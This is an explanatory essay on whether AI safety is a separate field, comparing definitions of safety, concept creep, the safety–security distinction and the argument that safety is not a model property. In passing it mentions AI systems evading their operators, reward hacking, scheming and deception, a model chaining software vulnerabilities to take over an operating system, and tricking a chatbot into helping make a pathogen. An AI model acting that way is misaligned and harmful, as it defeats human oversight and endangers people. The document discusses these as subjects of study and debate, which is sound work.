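# Is AI safety a separate field? The arguments that it dissolves into the wider AI transition, and the replies

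## The claim and the terms it uses

The term "AI safety" commonly refers to research and policy work intended to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. This includes testing AI models for dangerous abilities, training them to refuse harmful requests, studying how they work internally, and drafting rules for the companies that build them. Writers disagree about how broadly to define the field, and several doubt, for different reasons, that it is worth treating as a separate field at all. Their combined claim is that some of this work is ordinary engineering, some is politics, and the rest is part of the larger job of guiding society through the AI transition, so no separate field remains. The AI transition is the change from today's world to one in which AI does most of the work and makes many of the decisions. Opponents reply that however AI safety work is divided among these areas, a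 hard technical problem is left over.

### An obedient AI and a coup

Is it a failure of AI safety if an AI system helps its owner seize a country because he asked it to? Suppose a firm builds a system that does exactly what its owner asks, does not deceive him, has no goals of its own, and stops when he tells it to. At his request, it plans the operation, breaks into the army's communications, and does the clerical and technical work for which earlier plotters needed thousands of willing people. The owner rules the country by the end of the week.

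Well-informed people answer differently, usually because they start from different definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a large assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". A coup is malicious misuse, so on this definition the system was unsafe. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate hostile acts to security, so on its definition the coup is not a safety failure. The coup doesn't fit neatly under security either, at least if security means resistance to cyberattacks and leaks, because the man giving the orders owned the system and nobody attacked it.

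Engineers who work on safety-critical systems use the word "safety" in yet another sense. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts their usage, and its main objection is that AI developers have treated "the system does what we meant it to do" as a safety measure. A system can meet a well-intentioned specification and still hurt people. In the coup, the specification was not even well-intentioned, so the machine's perfect obedience is no evidence that it was safe. By contrast, a forum post, *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, lists how society can use the technology responsibly among the issues that persist once safety is solved, which would put the coup outside AI safety altogether.

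Everyone in this disagreement accepts the same account of what happened, so the dispute is only about a word unless the answer would change what someone should do. A reader commenting under *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, imagined two possibilities. In a just world, the measures that guard against coups would look much like those that guard against a takeover by AI itself. In a cynical one, which the commenter did not endorse, leaders would "guard against coups" by installing their own allies to supervise the AI laboratories. The classification hardly matters if the remedies overlap, but if they differ, it determines who gets the job and possibly the budget.

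### The vocabulary

Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues define it more loosely, so that the intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The plotter's system was aligned with its owner and badly misaligned with everyone else in the country, so calling an AI aligned conveys very little unless the speaker says whom it is aligned with.

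AI existential safety is the part of AI safety concerned with human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across most intellectual work; a superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all of it. A sociotechnical analysis treats a technology together with the people and institutions around it.

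Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. By that definition the coup involves no loss of control, since one man controls the AI, yet his fellow citizens have lost control of their country. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) allows for such cases. It argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without any AI gaining it, and that much of the existing literature never defines being in control. Gradual disempowerment is a slower process in which people lose influence as institutions come to need them less, without any AI revolting. It is similar to what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for important decisions.

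### How the label changed

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and long-standing member of the community he describes, recounts the history of some of this confusion in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*. By his account, people who worried that AI might destroy humanity adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He regards this as an effort to gain legitimacy by widening the subject to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda from that period.

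*Mind the Gap!* (2025) instead describes the same agenda as turning the philosophical worries of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence, into problems that a technical researcher could work on. The agenda named five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system collects its reward without doing what its designers intended), scalable oversight (supervision that keeps up as systems grow more capable), safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from training. *Mind the Gap!* connects negative side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine devoted to making paperclips, and scalable oversight to the supervision of a superintelligence.

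The accounts are compatible, since one list can translate an old worry and also make it presentable to outsiders. But they have different implications for whether the field is unified. There is reason to expect unity if the everyday problems are small versions of the frightening ones, but not if the name was made broad largely to gain respectability. Krueger's account of the motives is one participant's recollection, and he presents it as such.

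The term "AI safety" became popular enough that its meaning was diluted. When Krueger joined the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) as a founding research director, he found that Yarin Gal, who held the same post, accepted "AI safety" as a description of his own work but not "AI existential safety". Krueger's colleagues had popularised the longer phrase to counter that dilution. Critch and Krueger (2020) used it early on in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines how each of twenty-nine research directions of the day might benefit existential safety. They warned that none was sure to help if people deployed its results without forethought and oversight. Another attempt to divide the field, into "short-term" and "long-term" safety, grouped AI ethics with self-driving cars, although the two fields had almost nothing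 in common. The division also implied that the existential danger was far off, which Krueger never accepted.

"Alignment" began as a narrow term. According to Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, it originally meant the hard technical core of existential safety, which was how to make an AI system so closely in line with your wishes that you can delegate to it and trust it not to act against you. Many AI researchers thought this silly until GPT-3, the precursor of ChatGPT. GPT-3 did not follow instructions. To get it to translate the names of fruit into French, a user had to type the start of a list of translations for it to continue. Alignment techniques let people use this ability without such tricks, and many researchers began to use "alignment" to mean getting language models to do what we want.

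That use blurs distinctions, which Krueger thinks is dangerous. An AI that behaves as intended (intent alignment) may not act according to a person's values (value alignment), and a translation app needs only intent alignment. Assurance, the ability to tell whether the training has worked, is another, possibly harder, problem. Krueger says that when a company announces that its model is aligned, this means the model seems aligned to the company.

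Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" was overtaking "safety" and referred more specifically to existential danger. The connotations have since swapped, and a researcher more recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The latest rival term, "AI security", arose partly for political reasons. Krueger reports that the Trump administration and technology interests tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, and some rebranding followed. Leicht, in *No more neutral experts*, doubts that a new name will help much, because it does not address the deeper shifts that hurt the case for safety policy.

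### Four things "the field dissolves" can mean

Dissolving a problem means showing that it came from how someone framed the question, while solving it means answering the question. The word "dissolve" is ambiguous when applied to a whole field, and people who seem to agree may hold quite different views.

One argument is that the concept is incoherent because "AI safety" covers things that do not fit together and so has no single subject. Evidence for this has to come from how people use the term, and *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* offers some. It finds that "safety" now covers more than it does in safety science, including new kinds of concern, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder ones, such as mental wellbeing. The paper does not judge whether that is progress. A concept can be broad and still coherent, as "health" is. Showing incoherence would take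 a case on which competent speakers keep contradicting each other even after each has stated a definition. The coup is not obviously such a case, and philosophers such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), think a good concept is available.

A different claim is that the work cannot be told apart from other work. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, complains that alignment research, advertised as a defence against extinction, has turned into the old business of "building a product that people will pay for". Krueger's story about GPT-3 is consistent with this claim. Testing it requires looking at actual projects, not surveys of usage, to see whether anybody could sort them by what they produce. Even if nobody could, this would not undermine the concept of AI safety. An engineer who thickens a girder makes a bridge safer and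 also lets it carry heavier lorries, and nobody infers that bridge safety is a muddled idea.

Someone may instead mean that the problem is real and clear but only part of a larger one. *Alignment is not all you need* describes some of the other parts. The actor that builds advanced AI might use it to dominate all others, and even if it does not, it is unclear how people would keep any economic power once AI has automated the jobs. One can test this view by assuming the AI is obedient, as in the coup, and estimating how much danger remains. That estimate depends on political and economic forecasts, so laboratory findings about separating research projects cannot settle it. The view is also hard to reconcile with the charge of incoherence, since one cannot measure how much of the larger problem is due to AI safety without being able to say what AI safety is.

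The mildest view is that the problem is real but the label "AI safety" should be dropped. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* argues for "alignment", because "safety" suggests that a harmless but useless AGI would count as a win. Andrew Ng, in *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, prefers "responsible AI", because he thinks applications are safe or unsafe, not the technology. Both would drop the word "safety", but they disagree about almost all of the substance. The relevant evidence for such proposals is about how words affect audiences, as in Krueger's remarks on "wokeness".

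In *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, Shapira writes, "Real AI safety is a nonexistent field." He means that AI companies only pretend to work on a problem that will kill us, but read alone, the sentence sounds like a flat statement of the claim that AI safety dissolves into the wider AI transition.

### The argument in numbered premises

No published essay appears to state the whole claim. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* has the closest title, but it argues only that safety is a property of the complete system, not of the AI component inside it. The argument below is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom asserts all of it.

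1. "AI safety" does not name one concept.
2. Whether an AI is safe depends on where and how people use it, so safety is not a property of the AI itself.
3. Nobody can reliably tell safety research from capabilities research.
4. If every AI system did what its operators wanted, much of the danger would remain.
5. The problem has no final solution; institutions will have to go on managing it.
6. The dangers are of familiar kinds, and the engineering, law and politics that societies already have can deal with them.
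7. No technical problem remains that those other fields would not take up.

Therefore AI safety is not a separate field.

Premise 2 comes from Snover, who argues that installing a model to recommend diagnoses in a rural emergency room that no physician oversees changes the danger without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Yun, in another "category error" essay, observes that harmful and beneficial systems can share their mathematics and hardware, and attributes the whole difference to human intentions and institutions. Premise 5 comes from Casper's *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, which opens with Plutarch's remark that politics is not a chore to be finished and put aside. Premise 6 comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can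 and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, takes a partly similar view by treating AI safety as the latest part of systems safety, but it calls for broadening the safety agenda rather than abolishing it.

The first five premises could all be true and premise 7 still be false. Even if the word is muddled, the surroundings matter enormously, the research is too mixed to separate, and most of the danger is political and permanent, there could still be an open technical question about how to make a superintelligence do what anyone at all wants. The coup story cannot show otherwise, because it assumes from the start that the plotter has an obedient AI, and defenders of the field say that how to get one is still an open question. Premise 6, if true,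 would support premise 7 the most, and it is also the most openly empirical of the premises.

The two sides may not disagree about premise 4. An alignment researcher who commented under *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* denied that people in that line of work generally think alignment is sufficient, and asked whom specifically Casper was arguing against. Krueger reports that people in existential safety often do assume it is sufficient. These accounts of their colleagues conflict, but the premise can be true whichever is right. Even if the alignment problem is only part of the danger, it may still be unsolved.

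## Whether "AI safety" names one concept

The quickest answer to the charge that "AI safety" names no single concept is to define one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition covers harms of any size, intended or not, whenever they occur, and research that uses any method.

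This may sound too obvious to dispute, and they expect many researchers to agree, but they think the same researchers often act as if it were false. A group's manifest concept is the one its members believe they are applying, while its operative concept is the one that determines how they use the term in practice. For example, someone may define AI safety as preventing harm from AI but treat research on biased algorithms, misinformation or the unauthorised use of artists' work as outside the field.

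### The concept it would be best to have

Because the evidence from usage is mixed, Harding and Kirk-Giannini turn to conceptual engineering, which means asking which concept people ought to use, given what they need it for. They think the concept should explain why the field's standard research programmes belong together. This is not obvious, since one is philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reason to seek power and another is statistical work on detecting unusual inputs. They think using the concept should also help reduce the harm that AI does, because a field's borders affect which projects get priority and which experts politicians consult.

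They compare the Safety Conception with two narrower ideas found in practice. The Catastrophic Conception limits AI safety, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic risks from future systems. They point out that even Wikipedia's entry, after giving a broad definition, adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, so a project belongs only if it uses that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. If this conception required only the aim of reducing harm, and not these methods, it would be the same as the Safety Conception.

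In their view, both ideas are poor explanations. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and work on interpretability (how a model operates internally) or on training from human preferences has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and limiting the field to catastrophe hides this shared cause. Limiting it to engineering methods would exclude the philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training.

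To compare the conceptions on harm reduction, they imagine three research communities, each following a different one. The community that follows the Safety Conception ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The other two automatically demote some useful projects because the harm is too small or too near, or because the method isn't engineering. The catastrophic conception also encourages gatekeeping. Two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, but only the team already convinced of the larger danger would present it as a lesson about future systems and so get it counted as safety research. Some worry that work on catastrophes would suffer under the broader Safety Conception. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, though they suspect it would not rank above other work on merit.

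This second argument is weaker than the first, because an ideal rule for setting priorities was bound to beat the two restricted rules it is compared with. Cardiologists automatically give broken legs low priority, but this doesn't harm patients, because the hospital also has an orthopaedic department. A narrow field of AI safety would leave the public worse off only if nobody else worked on the harms it excluded, or if it had taken most of the money and political attention. That may be the situation now. If so, it is a good reason to change how funders behave, but a weaker reason to adopt a definition that is meant to last.

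### Creep, and where it starts

Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe a movement in the opposite direction. They take their baseline definition of safety from safety science, the discipline behind the safety rules for industries such as transport and nuclear power. In safety science, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the harms that matter are those to human health, property and the environment. Industries make different value judgements about which risks are acceptable. Fearnley and Habli choose this baseline because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science, international standards such as the car industry's ISO 26262 reflect its definition, and people in the field largely agree on what "safety" means.

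"Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of harm-related concepts. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against someone less powerful. The concept crept vertically when people began to apply it to milder conduct, such as a single act or an unintended one, and horizontally when they applied it to new kinds, such as shunning a colleague at work.

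Fearnley and Habli find both horizontal and vertical creep in AI. A discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit put bias and disruption to labour markets under safety. They count this as horizontal creep, along with the inclusion of existential risk. Vertical creep occurs when researchers who once confined themselves to injury and severe psychological damage begin to measure anxiety, loneliness or dependence on a chatbot. Much of this follows from the technology itself, since a chatbot can make its user emotionally dependent on it in a way that a reactor's control system could not. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports growing pressure to extend the older definition, which focuses on physical harm, to the ways in which AI reinforces systemic harms.

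How far the concept of "AI safety" has crept depends on the starting point. Lin, Sun and Shroff trace it to worries, from the mid-2000s onwards, about hypothetical AGI and superintelligence. From that starting point, extinction is the original subject and biased hiring tools are a later addition. It is also odd to class extinction as a new kind of harm when death comes first on any list of harms to health. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk covers more than death, including the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. This is a good reason to treat permanent disempowerment as a new kind of harm, but a much weaker one for treating everyone's death that way.

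They say the wider concept encourages people to manage risk across the whole life of a system and to notice how different harms interact. They also say it improves safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Because "safety" might mean many things, the writer has to state which harms the safety case covers, for whom, and why the remaining risk is tolerable.

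Using "safety" this broadly causes quarrels within the field and a loss of focus. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration issued at the 2023 summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". People who use one word for safety and every other good property also find it harder to see when they are trading one for another. Fearnley and Habli warn that an "everything is a safety issue" approach could make the concept useless in practice, although they think a strict return to the old definition would miss real harms.

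Other institutions have been narrowing the word. Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) observes that the leading AI developers' safety frameworks converge on three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. The frameworks set thresholds at which a company must act, but most have none for discrimination, with Nvidia's and Cohere's as exceptions. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported experts' concern that the American and British governments might leave out problems such as biased decisions by treating safety mainly as a security matter. Creep alone does not explain why the word is widening in some places and narrowing in others.

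### Accidents, attacks and the word "safe"

Lin, Sun and Shroff distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety deals with accidents and security with deliberate attacks, and the two call for different tools. In their example, Alice sends Bob some text with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the number from what he receives, and if the numbers don't match, he knows that noise on the line has corrupted the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can alter the text and compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Others have adopted this definition of safety, including *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own over many steps.

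In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf instead distinguishes safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety work stops a system from harming its surroundings, while security work stops the surroundings, which often include an adversary, from harming the system. She also distinguishes safety from good performance, using the example of a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car must get into the right lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve by more than a set amount.

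These two lines give different results for the same event. Suppose a man tricks a chatbot into helping him make a pathogen. On Khlaaf's test this is a safety problem, because the harm runs from the system to the world. Lin, Sun and Shroff put attacks that get round a chatbot's filters under security, but they also list avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" among the tasks of safety. So they seem to count it as a safety failure if the chatbot gives the recipe to anyone who asks, and a security failure if it gives the recipe only when tricked. The distinction is more useful to the engineers who must fix the chatbot than to the people who catch the disease.

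Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has doubts about the word "safe" itself. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (2022 or earlier), he follows Yudkowsky in setting a very low standard, under which an AGI is safe if the chance that deploying it kills more than a billion people is 50 per cent or less. He thinks humanity is nowhere near knowing how to meet even this standard with a system powerful enough to matter. He also thinks a team that met it would have solved most of the problem and could reduce the risk much further. He compares this to a probabilistic circuit that gives the right answer 51 per cent of the time, which an engineer can usually improve easily. The comparison is imperfect because one way to improve such a circuit is to run it many times and take the majority answer, which nobody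 can do with a deployment that may kill everyone the first time.

Soares also objects that safety is only a stand-in for the real goal, a very good long-run future. He worries that people who talk about AI safety will treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, which ordinary engineers do not do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take a compatible view, since they do not count research on how AI might help people flourish as AI safety. But they keep the label as the name of one task among several, whereas Soares would give it up if it led people to mistake the task for the goal. A commenter on Krueger's first post about the two words raises a different doubt. The commenter argues that the idea of a "safe human" is absurd to an ant, because the difference in power makes humans unsafe whatever their intentions, and that an ant would do better to hope for a friendly human.

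### Six cases

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition classifies research projects, whereas the other definitions above describe systems or risks. To make them comparable, the table below shows whether preventing each case would be a task for AI safety under each definition. The sources state only some of these entries, and the rest are inferred from the wording of the definitions. The Engineering Conception has no column because it sorts projects by method, and researchers can study any of these cases with or without engineering.

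| Case | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Safety-science baseline | Khlaaf: direction of harm | Lin, Sun and Shroff: intent | Soares: a billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car misreads the road and crashes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hiring tool is biased | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot helps someone make a pathogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety or security, depending on how he got the help | Only if enough people could die |
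| A system that works as intended replaces workers | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Probably neither | No |
| An AI evades its operators | Yes | Yes | Only if it endangers health, property or the environment | Yes, if it harms its surroundings | Yes | Only if enough people could die |
| An obedient AI carries out its owner's coup | Yes, if there is violence; otherwise unclear | Depends on scale and permanence | Only the deaths and damage | Yes | Neither, on the formal definitions | No |

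No row has a plain "yes" in every column. Two definitions from safety engineering differ on the hiring tool. Khlaaf's covers any "undesirable or harmful" effect, and she uses biased output as an example of a hazard, while Fearnley and Habli treat algorithmic bias as a later addition to the concept. The job losses fit Lin, Sun and Shroff's definition awkwardly because nobody attacked the system and the employer intended to do without the workers. Habli's own definition in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", drops the list of health, property and environment, so whether it covers the job losses depends on which risks one finds acceptable.

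The coup exposes a difficulty in the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety, but later, to show that their definition is not trivially broad, they say that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. A violent coup is harmful on any view. But suppose the owner takes over without hurting anyone and then governs tolerably well. Whether preventing this is a matter of AI safety depends on whether losing self-government is itself a harm, which the definition leaves open.

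The Safety Conception classifies a project by its aim, so work can count as AI safety research even if it makes the world less safe. The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that progress on alignment probably does this on balance, since an AI that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini is sceptical of this argument in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, a reply to Yum. But if Yum were right, alignment research would make the obedient AI in the coup easier to build and would still be AI safety research, because the researchers mean to reduce harm.

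### From vague to confused

The disagreement in the table does not by itself show that the concept of AI safety is confused. A word is vague if it has borderline cases and ambiguous if it has several meanings, but it is confused only if contradictions remain after everyone has stated a definition. The table shows a good deal of ambiguity and some vagueness. Most of the columns are fairly consistent, and they differ in which kinds of harm they count, how large the harm has to be, and whether it matters that someone intended it.

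Medicine also has loose borders. Doctors disagree about whether ageing is a disease and whether cosmetic surgery is treatment, and public health officials disagree about whether gun violence and bad housing are their concern. Nobody concludes from this that medicine isn't a real subject. Car safety hasn't settled its central term either. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, objects to the industry's definition, "absence of unreasonable risk", because he thinks it means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall. He asks whether you would rather eat something poisonous, non-toxic or edible. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) rejects the approach of keeping losses below a tolerable probability and argues that the goal should be to eliminate them across all foreseen conditions. Car safety is still a real field despite these serious disputes about what "safe" means.

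A critic can reply that medicine has an undisputed centre. People argue about ageing, but everyone agrees that setting a broken leg is medicine. The car crash seems an equally clear case of AI safety, yet it gets a "no" in two of the six columns. A case that gets a "yes" in all six is one where, against everyone's wishes, an AI evades its operators and kills more than a billion people. The harm is enormous and unintended, it runs from the system to the world, and it falls on human health. So the definitions do have a common centre, although it is an event that has never happened and most safety researchers work on something else.

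In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on AI safety, narrowly defined. Interpretability, attacks meant to make models misbehave, and alignment training made up 72 per cent of these. Only 28 papers were mainly about keeping control of untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. If the field gets its money and attention by warning of catastrophe and then works on other things, the critic has found a more serious problem than unclear boundaries.

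But the count does not establish that. The models read only titles and abstracts, and the sample excluded research that appeared outside those conferences. Each paper also went into a single category, so a study of how to read a model's internal workings counts as interpretability even if its author hopes to use the method to catch a deceptive system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would expect most technical work to look neutral between large and small harms. Silva and Oduro stress that what counts as safety depends on the definition chosen. Their category is narrower than that of an earlier study of overlapping conferences, which counted general robustness and explainability as safety.

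A critic might instead look for a case where the different meanings do damage because an argument starts with one and ends with another. Khlaaf's complaint about developers is a plausible example. When a company calls its system safe, meaning that it does what was intended, the public takes this to mean that it will not hurt anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* points out that the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and SB 1047, a Californian bill on very large models, set different standards for what makes a model safe. A developer who met one standard and advertised its model as "safe" could also mislead somebody who had the other in mind.

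But stating the definition is enough to expose both errors, which suggests that the fault lies in how people talk. The bloodless coup is a harder case, because two people could accept the Safety Conception word for word and still disagree about it. They would be disagreeing about the meaning of "harm", though, as people also do in criminal law and political philosophy. If that disagreement showed that AI safety was a confused idea, it would show the same of many other ideas. The premise that "AI safety" does not name one concept is therefore true of how people speak, but it gives little support to the conclusion that there is no field.

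### Every harm from AI

The Safety Conception may create a different problem for those who want a separate field, because it is very wide. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that it is too liberal and reply that it excludes many things. Besides power, legitimacy and flourishing, they mention transparency valued for its own sake, and accountability where its purpose is justice for people already harmed. These exclusions show that the definition is not trivial. But it covers whatever harm AI does, so it will widen as AI does more, even if its wording stays the same.

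Electrical safety is about shocks and fires. Telephone fraud also depends on electricity, but nobody asks electrical inspectors to deal with it, because electricity is now involved in nearly everything and is no longer an informative way to group harms. If AI comes to do most of the work in hospitals, transport, offices and government, then preventing harm from AI will include most of what people now do to prevent harm from those sectors. The concept of AI safety would be as clear as it is today, but the field would have hardly anything left to be separate from.

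Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a piece of research may belong to several disciplines at once, as they explicitly allow. This reply defends the concept of AI safety but does less to defend the field, because they also use "field" to mean a recognisably cohesive community of researchers. They recommend more cohesion between those who study bias and those who study catastrophe than they have so far found. The Catastrophic Conception has the opposite problem, because it marks out a smaller and more distinctive subject only by excluding the car crash and the hiring tool.

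Fearnley and Habli quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who uses the example of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination and find jobs for people who had been laid off. An agency responsible for every harm from AI would have a similarly broad mix of duties. It would need a vehicle engineer for the crash, an employment lawyer for the hiring tool and a virologist for the pathogen, and all three could do much the same work in an existing organisation. It is less clear which existing organisation would employ the person who works on AI systems that evade their operators.

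## Whether safety belongs to the AI system or to its surroundings

One argument that AI safety is not a separate field is that an AI system cannot be safe or unsafe in itself. On this view, how much harm it does depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and what precautions other people have taken, so researchers who study only the system cannot make it safe. The claim that safety does not belong to the system is the second premise of the argument that the field dissolves, and it can mean two things. It could mean that the surroundings affect how much harm an AI does, which hardly anyone denies. But the argument works only if the surroundings are all that matters, so that swapping one AI for another in the same place would make no difference to safety. Few writers state that outright, though some come close.

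### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the best-known version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They use "model" to mean the trained program alone, without the product, filters and people around it. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it depends on how little information the model has when it receives a request.

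In phishing, a fraudster emails someone a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open the file. The harmful part is in the file, which the fraudster never shows to the model that writes the email. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write any emails, including those for legitimate users such as marketing departments.

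Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about bioweapons. They point out that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask along the way are ordinary synthetic biology questions. Similarly, a propagandist can produce disinformation without false statements by having an accurate model summarise true news stories and then adding the misleading context himself. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones did.

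They conclude that most defences against misuse belong at the point where an attack reaches its target. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of queries an account has made, which is much easier than judging each query as it arrives. They argue that red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, should assume that any model can be misused and find out what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that discovered a dangerous use it couldn't prevent would have to admit it was releasing the model anyway, which gives it a reason not to look.

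AI Snake Oil claims less than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They do not call red-teaming or alignment useless, and they make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They originally made the same exception for sexual images of adults who had not consented. A reader pointed out that the model lacks the information to determine whether anyone consented, so the case illustrates their argument well.

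The argument is strongest when the model sees only one part of the task, as chatbots usually did in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine a system that gathers details from social media, writes the phishing email, takes over the account and hides the traces. A single agent doing all of that would see the malicious attachment, and so would have most of the context it needed to refuse. An attacker could still get around a model that recognises the whole operation, but he would have to divide the work among several accounts, giving each an innocent-looking piece.

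One of their factual judgements is also out of date. They reported that open models, which anyone can download, added little risk in the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. By 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, had found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control of it. It is still useful to ask how much a model adds to existing risks, but the answer has to be worked out again for each new model.

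### Laptops, aeroplanes and hard disks

Ng makes a similar point in *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* with the example of "laptop safety". People can use a laptop well or irresponsibly, he says, but the laptop itself is neither safe nor unsafe. He grants that aeroplanes are different, since a badly built one is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot. His argument therefore depends on AI being more like a laptop, and the reason he gives is that AI is a general-purpose technology with many applications.

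A general-purpose machine can be unsafe in itself. Manufacturers have recalled laptops, for example, because the batteries could catch fire even when the user did nothing wrong. A better test, suggested by Ng's remark about the pilot, is whether an AI is likely to cause harm even when a careful and well-meaning person uses it. Nobody can determine this from the meaning of the word "technology", and the answer may differ between models.

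Ng also complains that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park slowed European AI by wasting time on science fiction. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023) criticized the same summit as "safety washing" that gave a platform to people with a poor record in conventional safety engineering. Both wanted less attention on advanced models in the abstract, but Ng wanted faster development, while AlgoSoc wanted governments to listen to safety engineers.

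Those engineers have a more careful version of the argument. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a method of safety analysis that treats an accident as a failure to control a whole system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts begin by defining the system, its goals and its losses. Snover, who attended a STAMP workshop at MIT, describes a loss as anything a stakeholder would be "pissed off about". A model on its own has no obvious stakeholders, so the analysis cannot begin until somebody says what the model is for.

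Snover compares an AI model to a hard disk. The manufacturer can say how often the disk fails, but asking whether it is safe makes no sense until someone decides where to use it. A hospital's records system is unsafe if the disk holds the only copy, but fine if the disk holds one of many copies spread over three distant data centres. Spreading the copies does not help if the data centres are all in Miami and a hurricane hits the city. Snover calls an app that can only report whether a photograph shows a hot dog safe, however capable the model inside it is, because the engineer has limited it to that one task.

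The hot dog app is a good example, but the companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI want agents that read files, write programs and run them. Each of these permissions removes some of the protection that Snover describes. The hard disk comparison is also limited because a disk's failures don't depend on the engineer's precautions. If a component typically fails by working around its restraints, an engineer can't assess the restraints separately from the component.

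General-purpose models raise a further difficulty because their developers cannot list all their future uses. Somebody therefore has to study how such a model tends to behave across many of them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Traditional safety engineering is downstream work, such as assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Work on the most advanced models is usually upstream, such as studying whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

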